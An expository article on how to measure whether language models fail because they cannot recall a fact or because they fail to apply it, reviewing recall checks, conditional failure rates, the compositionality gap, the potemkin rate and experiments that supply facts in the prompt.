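A stronger model may also find shortcuts in questions that passed a screen with a weaker one. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for nearly 12,000 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, then removed the questions it could often answer this way. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. KLEAR's screen shows the model the whole question, so these figures don't transfer directly, but GPT-5-nano could easily miss a shortcut that a frontier model finds.

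A model can answer from the options alone without taking a shortcut. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it may work out that the question is about recycling. The researchers count only the first as a shortcut, and they detect it by asking the model to guess the missing question. They also warn that repairing a benchmark can add faults. When one benchmark's makers used a model to write extra wrong options, some were implausible and others were correct.

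Dropping the options is usually simpler. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on a ten-option test about images when given neither the image nor the question. A numerical problem such as the ethanol one needs no options, and its wrong answers can be just as informative.

### Results with and without the knowledge

Kim and colleagues gave the 287 questions to eight models under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the question and its options. The second, a fact-supplied condition, added three statements of the required knowledge. The third added statements about how the rules relate to each other. The table gives average accuracy.

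| Models | A2: question only | A2: knowledge added | A2: relations also added | A3: question only | A3: knowledge added | A3: relations also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Korean models | 49.1% | 86.8% | 92.7% | 37.0% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6% | 47.4% | 59.0% | 23.4% | 36.8% | 50.7% |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 | 70.5% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 64.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

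With the knowledge supplied, every model except Aya Expanse 32B scored 83.3–100% at A2. At A3, the same seven models scored only 62.7–94.3%. Adding the relations improved A3 accuracy for all eight models, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. (Aya's low scores are partly a formatting problem, because 15.6% of its responses contained no answer that the researchers could extract.)

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 classify the errors that the three Korean models made without help. They used the 30 original questions with both an A2 and an A3 version, so all three levels required the same knowledge. Application failures made up 37.3% of the errors at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. Kim and colleagues conclude that harder application produces failures that more knowledge would not prevent. The results support this for some of the errors, but probably for less than 76.9% of those at A3.

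### How many of the errors are application failures?

GPT-5.4's classifications don't fit well with what happened when the researchers supplied the knowledge. Across all the A2 questions, the three Korean models made 119 errors, and GPT-5.4 classified 25.2% of them as knowledge failures. Yet supplying the knowledge cut the errors to 31, a fall of 74%. At A3, GPT-5.4 classified 19.5% of 395 errors as knowledge failures, but supplying the knowledge cut the total to 203, a fall of 49%.

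Many of the supposed application failures therefore disappeared when the prompt included the rule. Some may have been in-problem recall failures. In others, the model may have recalled the rule incompletely, or the added text may have hinted at which rules mattered. The "knowledge failure" label doesn't help separate these cases, because it covers both a wrongly recalled fact and a rule the model never considered.

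The gain from adding the relations is also ambiguous. On the A3 fire-debris question, the Korean model A.X K1 first chose the headspace method. Given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction. It chose adsorption only after the prompt explained that the classification depends on how the vapor is captured, not where. That explanation is itself a fact about forensic chemistry, so if A.X K1 could not have stated it when asked, its earlier error was not an application failure in the sense used here.

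The best evidence of application failures is the errors that remained after the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the relations. At A3, these errors made up 18.7% of the Korean models' answers and 4.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures may be slightly too high, because the prompt may sometimes have left out a fact the model needed. The researchers wrote the added statements without looking at the individual questions, and condensed each bundle's knowledge into three statements.

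The researchers chose nearly all the original questions because at least two of the three Korean models had failed them, and kept new ones only if GPT-5-nano failed them. The accuracy figures therefore come from unusually difficult questions and are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

Selection may also have exaggerated the shift from knowledge failures to application failures. On the 30 matched sets, knowledge failures fell from 41.8% of the errors at A1 to 14.3% at A3, although the questions required the same knowledge. An increase in total errors can't explain a fall that large, because the Korean models already got most of the A1 questions wrong. The A1 questions were selected because these models had failed them, so they may include many chance lapses of recall that did not recur on the new versions. GPT-5.4 may also have been more likely to classify an error as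 an application failure when the question was visibly about applying a rule.

Thirty sets are too few to measure the effect of application demand precisely. No model scored higher at A3 than at A2, but only A.X K1's drop, from 51.7% to 21.7%, was statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels.

The most useful addition would be a recall check. None of the three conditions includes direct questions about the knowledge units, so testers can't calculate a conditional failure rate. The final set has 165 original questions with about eight units each, so a full check would cover roughly 1,300 facts. At 16 answers per fact, each model would need to give about 21,000 short answers. A tester could reduce that number by checking only the rule that decides each question and that rule's closest competitor.

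*Omanic* (2026) describes a question set that makes such a check easier. Each of its 967 test questions requires four facts and comes with four single-fact questions, which can serve as the direct questions, and their answers.

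## Measuring how often a stated fact goes unused

The conditional failure rate is the share of applied problems a model gets wrong, counting only problems whose facts passed the recall check. In the sample recall check, 412 facts passed and 179 failed. If the tester writes one problem for each fact that passed, and the model gets 103 of them wrong, the rate is 103/412, or 25%. Chance could move that figure by about 4 percentage points either way. With only 40 problems, it could move it by about 13.

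The rate leaves out facts that failed the check, so a model that knows very little can still have a low rate. It also counts every error that follows a passed check, including errors caused by faulty problems or bad grading. A rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to recall a quarter of the facts when it needed them.

*Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to separate the knowledge a model holds from the knowledge it can use. Its method, XTEVAL, first finds which of about 34,000 encyclopedic facts, such as where Barack Obama studied, a model can complete correctly. The researchers then trained the model on a task using 60% of those facts and tested it on the other 40%. The task was to pick out a statement such as "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard" from several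 hundred alternatives, most of them false or irrelevant. The model's "usable knowledge" is the share of facts it holds multiplied by its accuracy on this task.

OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, could complete 34% of the facts. Only OPT-13B, about 100 times larger, could use that many. Larger models could complete more facts but were no better at using them. These models are now very old, and the extra training on the task complicates the result, because a model could fail by learning the task badly. Accuracy dropped sharply on types of fact that the training had left out, even though the model could complete those facts too.

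The two best-known conditional failure rates are the compositionality gap, which measures failures to combine facts, and the potemkin rate, which measures failures to apply definitions.

### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. A composed question needs several facts, and each of its sub-questions asks for one. For example, "Which came first, the telephone or flight?" needs two dates. The gap is the share of composed questions that a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. The paper's figures for GPT-3, a model from 2020, are now out of date, but the newer models in *ImplicitHop* also missed many two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately.

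Some later papers define the gap differently. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the drop in accuracy from single-fact questions to composed ones, which can be very different from the conditional failure rate. Suppose a model answers 70% of the sub-questions correctly, and gets both sub-questions right for 49 of 100 composed questions. It answers 42 of those 49 composed questions correctly, along with 3 of the other 51. Accuracy drops by 25 points, from 70% to 45%, but the conditional failure rate is only 7/49, or 14%. Most of the drop comes from facts the model couldn't state.

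### The potemkin rate

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can use the concepts they define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't fit it, and then correctly answers that they don't rhyme. The researchers call such a failure a *potemkin*, after the fake Potemkin villages. The potemkin rate is the share of uses a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly.

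They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the same concepts:

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
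| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate for that task. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so after doubling, a score of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. The post then mistakenly halves the rates for all three tasks, although the researchers doubled only the one for classification.

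The post's more serious objection is to the study's assumption about people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. They call a set of such questions a *keystone* and treat a correct definition as one. If models can pass a keystone and still misunderstand the concept, exams written for people are not valid tests of models. The post replies that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study never measured how often people who can define a concept misuse it.

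Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard for people, and they respond with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Hand-picked examples can't show how often people fail, though even the post's author doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. The lack of a human comparison weakens the claim that the failures are unlike human ones, but it doesn't affect the finding that these models often misused concepts they had just defined.

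The researchers also tried a stricter check, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition. It brought only modest gains. But to succeed, a model had to get ten more questions right in a row, and one that is right 90% of the time would do that in only 35% of cases.

The tasks make the rates hard to interpret. In one type of generation task, the model must produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated numbers. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail because it mishandles the numbers. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but only 18% and 27% of those in psychology. Each figure is based on roughly ten answers. The editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

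In a further test, the researchers had each model write examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one was a true example. Across nine models, the second answer contradicted the first in about 11% of cases. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a slant rhyme would accept its own bad examples, so contradictions suggest that the model uses the concept inconsistently, although some are probably ordinary slips.

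### How unreliable recall inflates the rate

If a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, and the lapses are independent, it recalls both only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. So even if the model combines facts perfectly, 19% of answers that need both will fail. With four facts, 34% will fail. If the model recalls each fact 99% of the time, these failure rates drop to 2% and 4%.

Asking each direct question once doesn't solve this, because a fact that the model recalls 90% of the time will usually pass. Yu and colleagues therefore required a model to answer each sub-question correctly and to give the right fact consistently across several phrasings. They tested six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about the dates and order of events. The phrasing test removed 15–44% of the cases in which a model had answered every sub-question correctly. Without it, the failure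 rate would have been 2.5–9.8 points higher, depending on the model.

Many failures remained, but the failure rate varied widely among three models with almost the same score for stable recall (87.7% to 89.9%). On the two-fact questions that passed both tests, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are tiny, but unreliable recall probably can't explain a difference that large.

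Another way to correct for unreliability is to keep every question and calculate how many the model should get right. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) links pairs of grade-school math problems, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. If a model solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second ones when given them separately, it should solve about 72% of the pairs. If it solves 60%, it falls 12 points short. Cheaper models did about as well as others on the original problems but much worse on the linked ones.

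This calculation assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the other, which is often false. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five recent models 400 puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden rule. The models had to use each rule in five ways, such as writing it as a program, spotting pairs that break it, and repairing a faulty pair. They succeeded in all five on 21–58% of the puzzles, which is 7.4–18.5 percentage points higher than the product of the five separate success rates, because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in every form. When difficulty varies like this, the product is too low a baseline, and using it can mask failures to combine or apply what a model knows.

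Beger and colleagues also measured how much of the inconsistency between tasks would appear if a single task were repeated. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had succeeded at all five tasks. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials when the model tried each task once, compared with 20.2% when it tried a single task five times. So most of the apparent inconsistency between tasks would also have appeared with repeats of the same task. The remaining difference of about 5 points is statistically significant, but it almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) if the comparison leaves out the task of inventing a new example.

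Another of the study's figures looks much more dramatic, but it can't show how often models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but got another task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. The researchers treat this as direct evidence of such contradictions, but a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, and the figure leaves out the correct answers. A tester instead needs the conditional failure rate, which is the share of all answers given after a correct program that were wrong.

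### How hard problems and bad grading inflate the rate

A model can recall every fact and still fail because the problem is hard. The fact-supplied condition estimates how often this happens. If 25% of the applied problems fail after a passed check, and 15% still fail when the tester supplies every fact, only 10 percentage points can be attributed to recall. In the example with 412 problems, supplying the facts would cut the wrong answers from 103 to about 62.

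Recall may also have failed on some of those 62, because one answer can contain both kinds of failure, as the answer of 50 to the ethanol problem does. The 10 points measure the errors that better recall alone would fix.

Failure rates with facts supplied in the prompt and with facts recalled from memory are comparable only if both conditions use the same problems. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts about invented families, places and numbers, and it still failed 32 of the 36 problems whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. They conclude that looking up facts in memory is not the main reason for failures on composed questions. The result does show that this model is bad at combining facts in a prompt. But the problems that relied on memory were about historical dates, so a tester can't subtract one failure rate from the other.

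The potemkin study has no condition in which the prompt supplies the definition. Its 40% failure rate for generation may therefore combine failures to recall the definition with failures that would have happened even with the definition in the prompt. Putting each model's own correct definition into the prompt would be an easy way to separate the two.

Grading errors also inflate the rate, because a correct answer that the grader rejects is counted as a failure to use a fact. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often models fail a math problem even though they can solve its separate steps. This happened in 33–48% of the groups of related problems, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 then reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the automatic grader couldn't read. Removing those cases lowered the rate to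 24–37% of the groups.

Some of the remaining failures are clearly application failures. On one group, a model solved both steps separately in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers and an outline of the solution. Recall can't explain that failure, and the problem was evidently solvable, since another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

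### Solved problems whose facts the model cannot state

The opposite mismatch also occurs. A model might correctly answer that the ethanol boils after 29 minutes but fail to give ethanol's boiling point when asked. It may have recalled the figure only in the context of the problem, remembered a similar worked example, or guessed. It may also have made a mistake on the direct question. The conditional failure rate doesn't capture these cases because it excludes every fact that fails the recall check.

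Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, looked for this mismatch in school mathematics. They used 4,118 questions from a data set that also records the answers of 18,066 students. GPT-4.1-mini labeled each question with the concepts it requires, from a list of 480 in New York State's mathematics standards. The standards also state which concepts build on which. One question counts as a prerequisite of another if each concept in the first leads up to some concept in the second. A question about addition might be a prerequisite of one about multiplication.

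For each question a student or model got right, the researchers calculated the share of its prerequisites that the same student or model also got right. Students had all the prerequisites right for 72.7% of the questions they solved. The best of eight models, Qwen3-80B, did so for 48.16%, although it was more accurate overall than the students (92.5% against 79.6%). The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge lacks the orderly structure of human knowledge, and that some correct answers probably come from pattern matching.

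The gap is much smaller when every prerequisite counts equally. Students got 93.6% of them right and Qwen3-80B got 93.9%. The headline figures are so far apart because they require a perfect score and the average question has 16.4 prerequisites, so a few scattered errors are enough to make a model look incoherent. If a model had an independent 92.5% chance of getting each prerequisite right, it would get 16 out of 16 only 29% of the time.

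That can't be the whole explanation, because students made more mistakes than Qwen3-80B and still had perfect scores more often. Their mistakes must have been less scattered. But students attempted only some of the questions, so a typical student probably had fewer prerequisites to get right. The number of prerequisites clearly matters. When the researchers repeated the analysis on questions whose labels they had checked by hand, which had an average of 7.7 prerequisites, the share with perfect scores rose to 81.6% for students and 55.7% for Qwen3-80B.

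The labels are another weakness, since the hand check confirmed only 317 of 400. A prerequisite question can also be harder than the question it is meant to prepare for. For example, a student who knows that 3 × 3 is 9 may well fail a long word problem about addition. The prerequisites come from a curriculum, not from the steps of a particular solution, so failing one is weaker evidence of a shortcut than failing a direct question about a fact the problem requires.

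### Counting both mismatches

A tester can record both mismatches by also setting problems for the facts that failed the recall check. Suppose the model solves 36 of the 179 problems whose facts failed. Together with the earlier results, this gives four cells:

| | Problem right | Problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact passed the recall check | 309 (52.3%) | 103 (17.4%) |
| Fact failed the recall check | 36 (6.1%) | 143 (24.2%) |

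The conditional failure rate uses only the top row. The bottom row is a useful check on the problems. Here the model solved 20% of the problems even though it couldn't reliably state the fact. If that figure were 60%, the tester should suspect that many of the problems have shortcuts, or that the recall check is too strict.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of this kind and summarizes it with a signed difference. This is the percentage of facts that the model could state but didn't use, minus the percentage that it used but couldn't state. In the example, the difference is 17.4% minus 6.1%, or +11.3 points. A positive number means that the model states more facts than it uses, and a negative number means the reverse.

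Their own study measures something else, namely whether a model correctly judges that it needs a tool, such as a search engine or a weather service. It doesn't test whether the model knows a fact. The researchers first asked 18 models which tools each of 1,076 tasks required, and then let the models carry out the tasks and recorded which tools they used. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks:

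| Model and type of task | Judged and acted correctly | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Judged wrongly, acted correctly | Judged and acted wrongly | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools needed | 55.3 | 38.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 | +35.7 |
| GPT-4o, tools needed throughout | 79.0 | 19.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +18.4 |
| GPT-4o, tools needed for some parts | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, no tools needed | 14.6 | 9.8 | 31.9 | 43.7 | −22.1 |

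On more than a third of the tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed none and then used one anyway. This resembles stating a fact and then ignoring it. GPT-4o's results show that the signed difference can be misleading without the four cells. On the tasks that need tools for some parts, the difference is exactly zero, even though GPT-4o both judged and acted wrongly 89.4% of the time. Over all the tasks, it is −2.9, which looks like near-perfect balance only because large mismatches in opposite directions cancel out.

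## Supplying the fact in the prompt

In the fact-supplied condition, the tester writes the fact into the applied problem. If the model has passed the recall check for that fact, an answer that becomes correct suggests that the model failed to recall the fact while working on the original problem. An answer that stays wrong suggests that the model failed to apply it.

The tester should run every problem with and without the supplied facts, including the problems the model solved unaided. In the example with 412 problems, supplying the facts cut the wrong answers from 103 to 62. That could mean 41 repairs, but it could also mean 50 repairs and 9 new errors because the added text sometimes confuses the model. A tester who reruns only the 103 failures will miss the new errors. Some of the repairs will also be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem half the time has an even chance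 of getting it right on the next try without the fact. Rerunning the failed problems without the facts shows how often this happens.

### The selection objection

Supplying a fact also shows the model which fact matters. Suppose a model is asked whether pasta with a package cooking time of 10 minutes will be done after boiling for 10 minutes in La Paz, about 3,600 meters above sea level. The model may answer yes even though it can state, when asked, that water boils at about 88 °C there. Adding that fact to the problem would probably change the answer to no, but the model may have needed only a hint that altitude matters, not the boiling point.

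This objection applies less to the ethanol problem, because asking when a liquid boils already points to its boiling point. A model that answers 40 has probably produced the wrong value for the right quantity. Both errors are in-problem recall failures. However, a hint to consider the altitude would fix the pasta answer, while a hint to consider the boiling point might not fix the ethanol answer.

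Supplying a fact can also repair an application failure. Suppose the model writes in its reasoning that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz, but answers yes without using this fact. Repeating the fact in the prompt may correct the answer just by making the fact more prominent. A tester who looks only at the final answers would wrongly record a recall failure. The same doubt applies to KLEAR, where supplying the rules repaired many errors that GPT-5.4 had classified as application failures.

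### How KRUX supplies facts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested supplied facts on a much larger scale in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They combined problems from ten existing benchmarks into SciReas, a suite of 15,567 science problems. They also developed KRUX, a method for studying how models recall and use the facts behind such problems. They applied KRUX mainly to three of the benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

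KRUX has three steps:

1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, turns that reasoning into a list of general facts. Its instructions are to write each fact as a self-contained sentence and to leave out details specific to the question.
3. The researchers put the list before the question and give both to the model they are testing. They do this five times, with the facts in a different random order each time.

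The source can be a stronger model or the tested model itself. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small models. On GPQA, Qwen scored 35.3% with the question alone, 34.2% with facts from its own reasoning, and 47.2% with facts from R1's. Llama scored 28.1%, 29.1% and 43.6%. (Guessing would give 25%.)

The researchers also trained new versions of both models on R1's written reasoning about math problems, science questions or both. These reasoning-tuned versions did better than the originals, and R1's facts helped them too:

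| Model | GPQA without R1's facts | GPQA with R1's facts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% | 11.9 |
| Qwen, tuned on math | 39.5% | 53.5% | 14.1 |
| Qwen, tuned on math and science | 40.8% | 54.5% | 13.7 |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% | 15.4 |
| Llama, tuned on math | 36.2% | 53.8% | 17.6 |
| Llama, tuned on math and science | 39.4% | 54.7% | 15.3 |

The paper's figure of at least 20% for the original models' gains is relative to their earlier scores. The gains were 8.7 to 15.4 percentage points on GPQA and on LabBench, a benchmark of biology laboratory tasks. With R1's facts, the original models also scored 4.1 to 5.8 points higher than the best reasoning-tuned models without those facts.

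Li and colleagues conclude that getting the right knowledge out of a model's weights is a major bottleneck. But they note that Qwen might have lacked R1's facts, or might have held them and failed to retrieve them. They did not ask Qwen direct questions about those facts, so this experiment can't separate missing facts from recall failures.

When both prompts included R1's facts, the math-tuned Qwen still scored 6.3 points higher on GPQA than the original. Better recall of those facts can't explain the gap, so the tuned model must have applied them better or recalled other useful facts. On LabBench, however, the two models scored about the same with R1's facts (41.2% and 41.4%).

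### How much do the facts give away?

The researchers show the nine facts they extracted from R1's reasoning on one GPQA question. The question describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene when they splice its RNA, and asks which of four structures is not involved: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. One fact is that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", and another is that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to exon skipping. Both are general statements about biology, but they come close to answering the question for two of the four options, so a reader who knew no biology could use them to narrow down the choice.

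Li and colleagues checked the facts from 300 pieces of reasoning by hand and found none that revealed the final answer. Accuracy also barely changed when each model was given its own facts, which they treat as further evidence against leaks. These results show that R1 was not adding its own knowledge to the lists, and that a list of facts does not help merely by making the prompt longer. But they can't rule out that the facts leak the source model's conclusions. If Qwen's own facts hint at the answer it had already reached, Qwen will tend to give that answer again and its score won't change. Hints in R1's facts would raise Qwen's score if R1 is right more often than Qwen.

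The size of the gain also depends on which model extracts the facts. Qwen gained 13.0 points on GPQA over its score with its own facts when R1 extracted the facts from R1's reasoning, but 8.5 points when Qwen3-30B did. The difference could come from how much detail each list includes, or from what each extractor counts as a fact. For a problem about converting cups to gallons, Qwen3-30B's list warned that a common error is giving the answer in the intermediate unit. That is advice on solving the problem, so if the model then corrected its answer, the correction would be poor evidence of a recall failure.

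A tester can avoid most of this by supplying only the fact that passed the recall check, in a plain sentence such as "ethanol boils at about 78 °C." Adding "so the liquid needs to warm by 58 degrees" would do part of the application for the model.

### Did tuning improve recall or selection?

The third KRUX experiment comes closest to separating missing facts from recall failures. Tuning on math had improved the models' answers to science questions, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had taught the models new facts or made them better at recalling facts they already had.

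They first extracted facts from the math-tuned models' reasoning and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with five to seven options. The original and tuned models did about equally well:

| Source of the facts | Original model | Math-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen's reasoning on GPQA | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Tuned Qwen's reasoning on MMLU-Pro | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Tuned Llama's reasoning on GPQA | 70.9% | 68.9% |
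| Tuned Llama's reasoning on MMLU-Pro | 74.5% | 74.1% |

Li and colleagues then put the tuned model's facts into the original model's prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the original Qwen scored 63.7% with the tuned model's facts and 59.0% with its own. They conclude that the tuned model probably hadn't learned these facts during tuning, and that it was better at recalling what both models knew.

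The multiple-choice results are averages, however, so the two models may recall different facts despite their similar scores. With scores of 72.3% and 73.0%, the tuned model could in principle recall facts that the original can't, up to 27.7% of all those tested. Such a large difference is unlikely between two versions of the same model, but a few useful facts that the original lacked would be enough to produce a gain of 4.6 points. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare recall fact by fact and supply only facts that the original model can state.

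The questions also test recognition, so the original model may have picked out facts that it could not have produced. Some of the answer keys may be wrong too. Each key comes from a statement in the tuned model's own reasoning, yet the tuned Qwen's answers differed from 27% of the keys from GPQA. If the statement behind a key was false, a model that answered correctly would lose a point.

Even if the original model could state every fact, the result would not show whether tuning had improved recall or selection. The lists for the gene therapy question suggest that selection played a part. The original Qwen's five facts concern R-loops and the therapy itself, and never mention lariats or polyA tails. The tuned Qwen's seven facts cover all four options. It may have recalled facts more easily, but it may also have considered more of the options and so brought up more of the facts it needed.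 (Its list also includes near-verdicts on the options, so the original model may have benefited from the tuned model's conclusions as well as its facts.)

A tester could separate these explanations by prompting the original model with the topics on the tuned model's list but not the facts, for example "consider lariats and polyA tails". If the topics produced most of the gain, the original model's main weakness would be selection. If only the full facts helped, the weakness would more likely be recall, provided that the facts didn't give the answer away.

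### Hiding the fact among others

Including other facts also reduces the help with selection, because the model has to pick out the one it needs. On MMLU-Pro, Li and colleagues mixed the facts for each question with facts from five other questions in the same subject. The original Qwen's gain over its score with its own facts fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's fell from 12.8 to 10.4. Across all eight original and tuned models, the average gain fell by about a third.

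The researchers take the remaining gain as evidence that the lists provide general knowledge rather than hints for a particular question. But the relevant list was still in the prompt, along with any hints it contained. The test shows that models can find useful statements among facts from six questions, which is much easier than finding them among everything they have learned. A stricter control would replace the relevant facts with the unrelated ones. If scores still rose, the gain would have little to do with the facts each question requires.

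Selection seems to cost more when the facts are buried in long documents. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, gave 14 models problems based on recent theoretical papers. Experts listed the concepts needed to solve each one, such as theorems and formulas. The models' average accuracy varied widely with the form in which they received this knowledge:

| Material in the prompt | Average accuracy |
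|---|---|
| Problem only | 55.9% |
| Problem and a list of the needed concepts | 75.4% |
| Problem and documents that contain the concepts | 62.9% |
| The same, plus documents on related topics that don't contain them | 51.2% |

Giving the models a ready-made list of concepts raised accuracy by 19.5 points, but giving them documents containing the same concepts raised it by only 7.0. Adding the distracting documents made the models do worse than they did with no help. A test that supplies only the necessary facts can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would do with a textbook or search results.

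Only part of this difference comes from selection. A document may explain a concept less clearly than the experts' list does. The researchers also cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters, which may have removed some of the concepts.

### Giving the sub-question without its answer

The most direct way to control for selection is to show the model the question that the fact answers, but not the answer. For the ethanol problem, the tester would add "What is ethanol's boiling point?" to the prompt. This tells the model which fact matters, but the model still has to recall the figure.

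Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tried this with tasks based on images and videos. They broke each task into smaller questions and recorded which ones depend on others. For example, adding up the dice in a picture requires knowing how many dice there are and what each top face shows. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma-4-31B on 30 kinds of questions that depend on earlier answers. The models' average accuracy was 0.53 with no help, 0.58 with the earlier questions in the prompt, and 0.71 with both the earlier questions and their correct answers.

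The questions alone produced 0.05 of the total gain of 0.18, or a little over a quarter, so most of the benefit came from the answers, at least for these two models. The questions alone added no more than 0.06 in any category of task, while the questions and answers together added 0.09 for spatial tasks and up to 0.26 for "cognitive" tasks such as counting and causal reasoning.

The share could be much higher for stored facts. Most of the answers in this study have to be read from an image, and a model that misreads a die will probably misread it again even if the prompt draws attention to it. A model that has passed a recall check can already answer the sub-question, so pointing to the right fact may be enough.

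Hu and colleagues also put wrong answers in the prompt, this time with 12 models. Accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.45 on perception tasks but rose slightly on cognitive tasks, from 0.41 to 0.45. Correct answers raised accuracy on cognitive tasks to 0.72. So some of the benefit of supplied information can come from how it lays out the steps of a task, even when its content is false.

Supplying a wrong value can also show whether the model uses the prompt. If the tester writes that ethanol boils at 90 °C, a model that uses this figure will answer 35 minutes, and a model that relies on its own knowledge will answer 29. With the true figure in the prompt, both would answer 29. However, a model may have good reason to reject a false boiling point, so an invented liquid with a stated boiling point of 90 °C is a cleaner test of application.

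When a problem requires several facts, the tester should also supply them one at a time. In the image and video tasks, supplying only the most helpful answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That answer was often not the one to the question models found hardest. On one task, supplying the answer to one earlier question raised a score from 0.27 to 0.65, although the models did worse on a different earlier question. A low score in the recall check is therefore not enough to show which fact is limiting the model's performance.

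The table summarizes the controls for the ethanol problem. The irrelevant sentence could be one about the color of the container.

| Text added to the problem | What it suggests if more answers become correct |
|---|---|
| None (a second run) | Some of the original errors were chance |
| A true but irrelevant sentence | Extra text helps, whatever its content |
| "What is ethanol's boiling point?" | The model can recall the fact when the prompt points to it |
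| The boiling points of six liquids, including ethanol | The model can pick out the right fact when it is in the prompt |
| "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C" | The model lacked the fact, did not call it up, or gave it too little weight |

The results are most useful when compared. If the sub-question repairs 30 of the 103 errors and the plain fact repairs 41, most of the repairs needed only a pointer to the right fact. If the sub-question instead repairs only 12 and a second run repairs 10, nearly all the improvement came from supplying the figure itself.

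### Facts that are present but unused

Even with R1's facts in the prompt, Qwen answered 52.8% of the GPQA questions incorrectly. KRUX treats errors that persist as signs of limited reasoning, but that inference is valid only if the supplied facts are true and sufficient. R1 could have left out a necessary fact, or answered the question incorrectly and supplied a false one. A tester can check by having a person or a stronger model solve the problem using the supplied facts.

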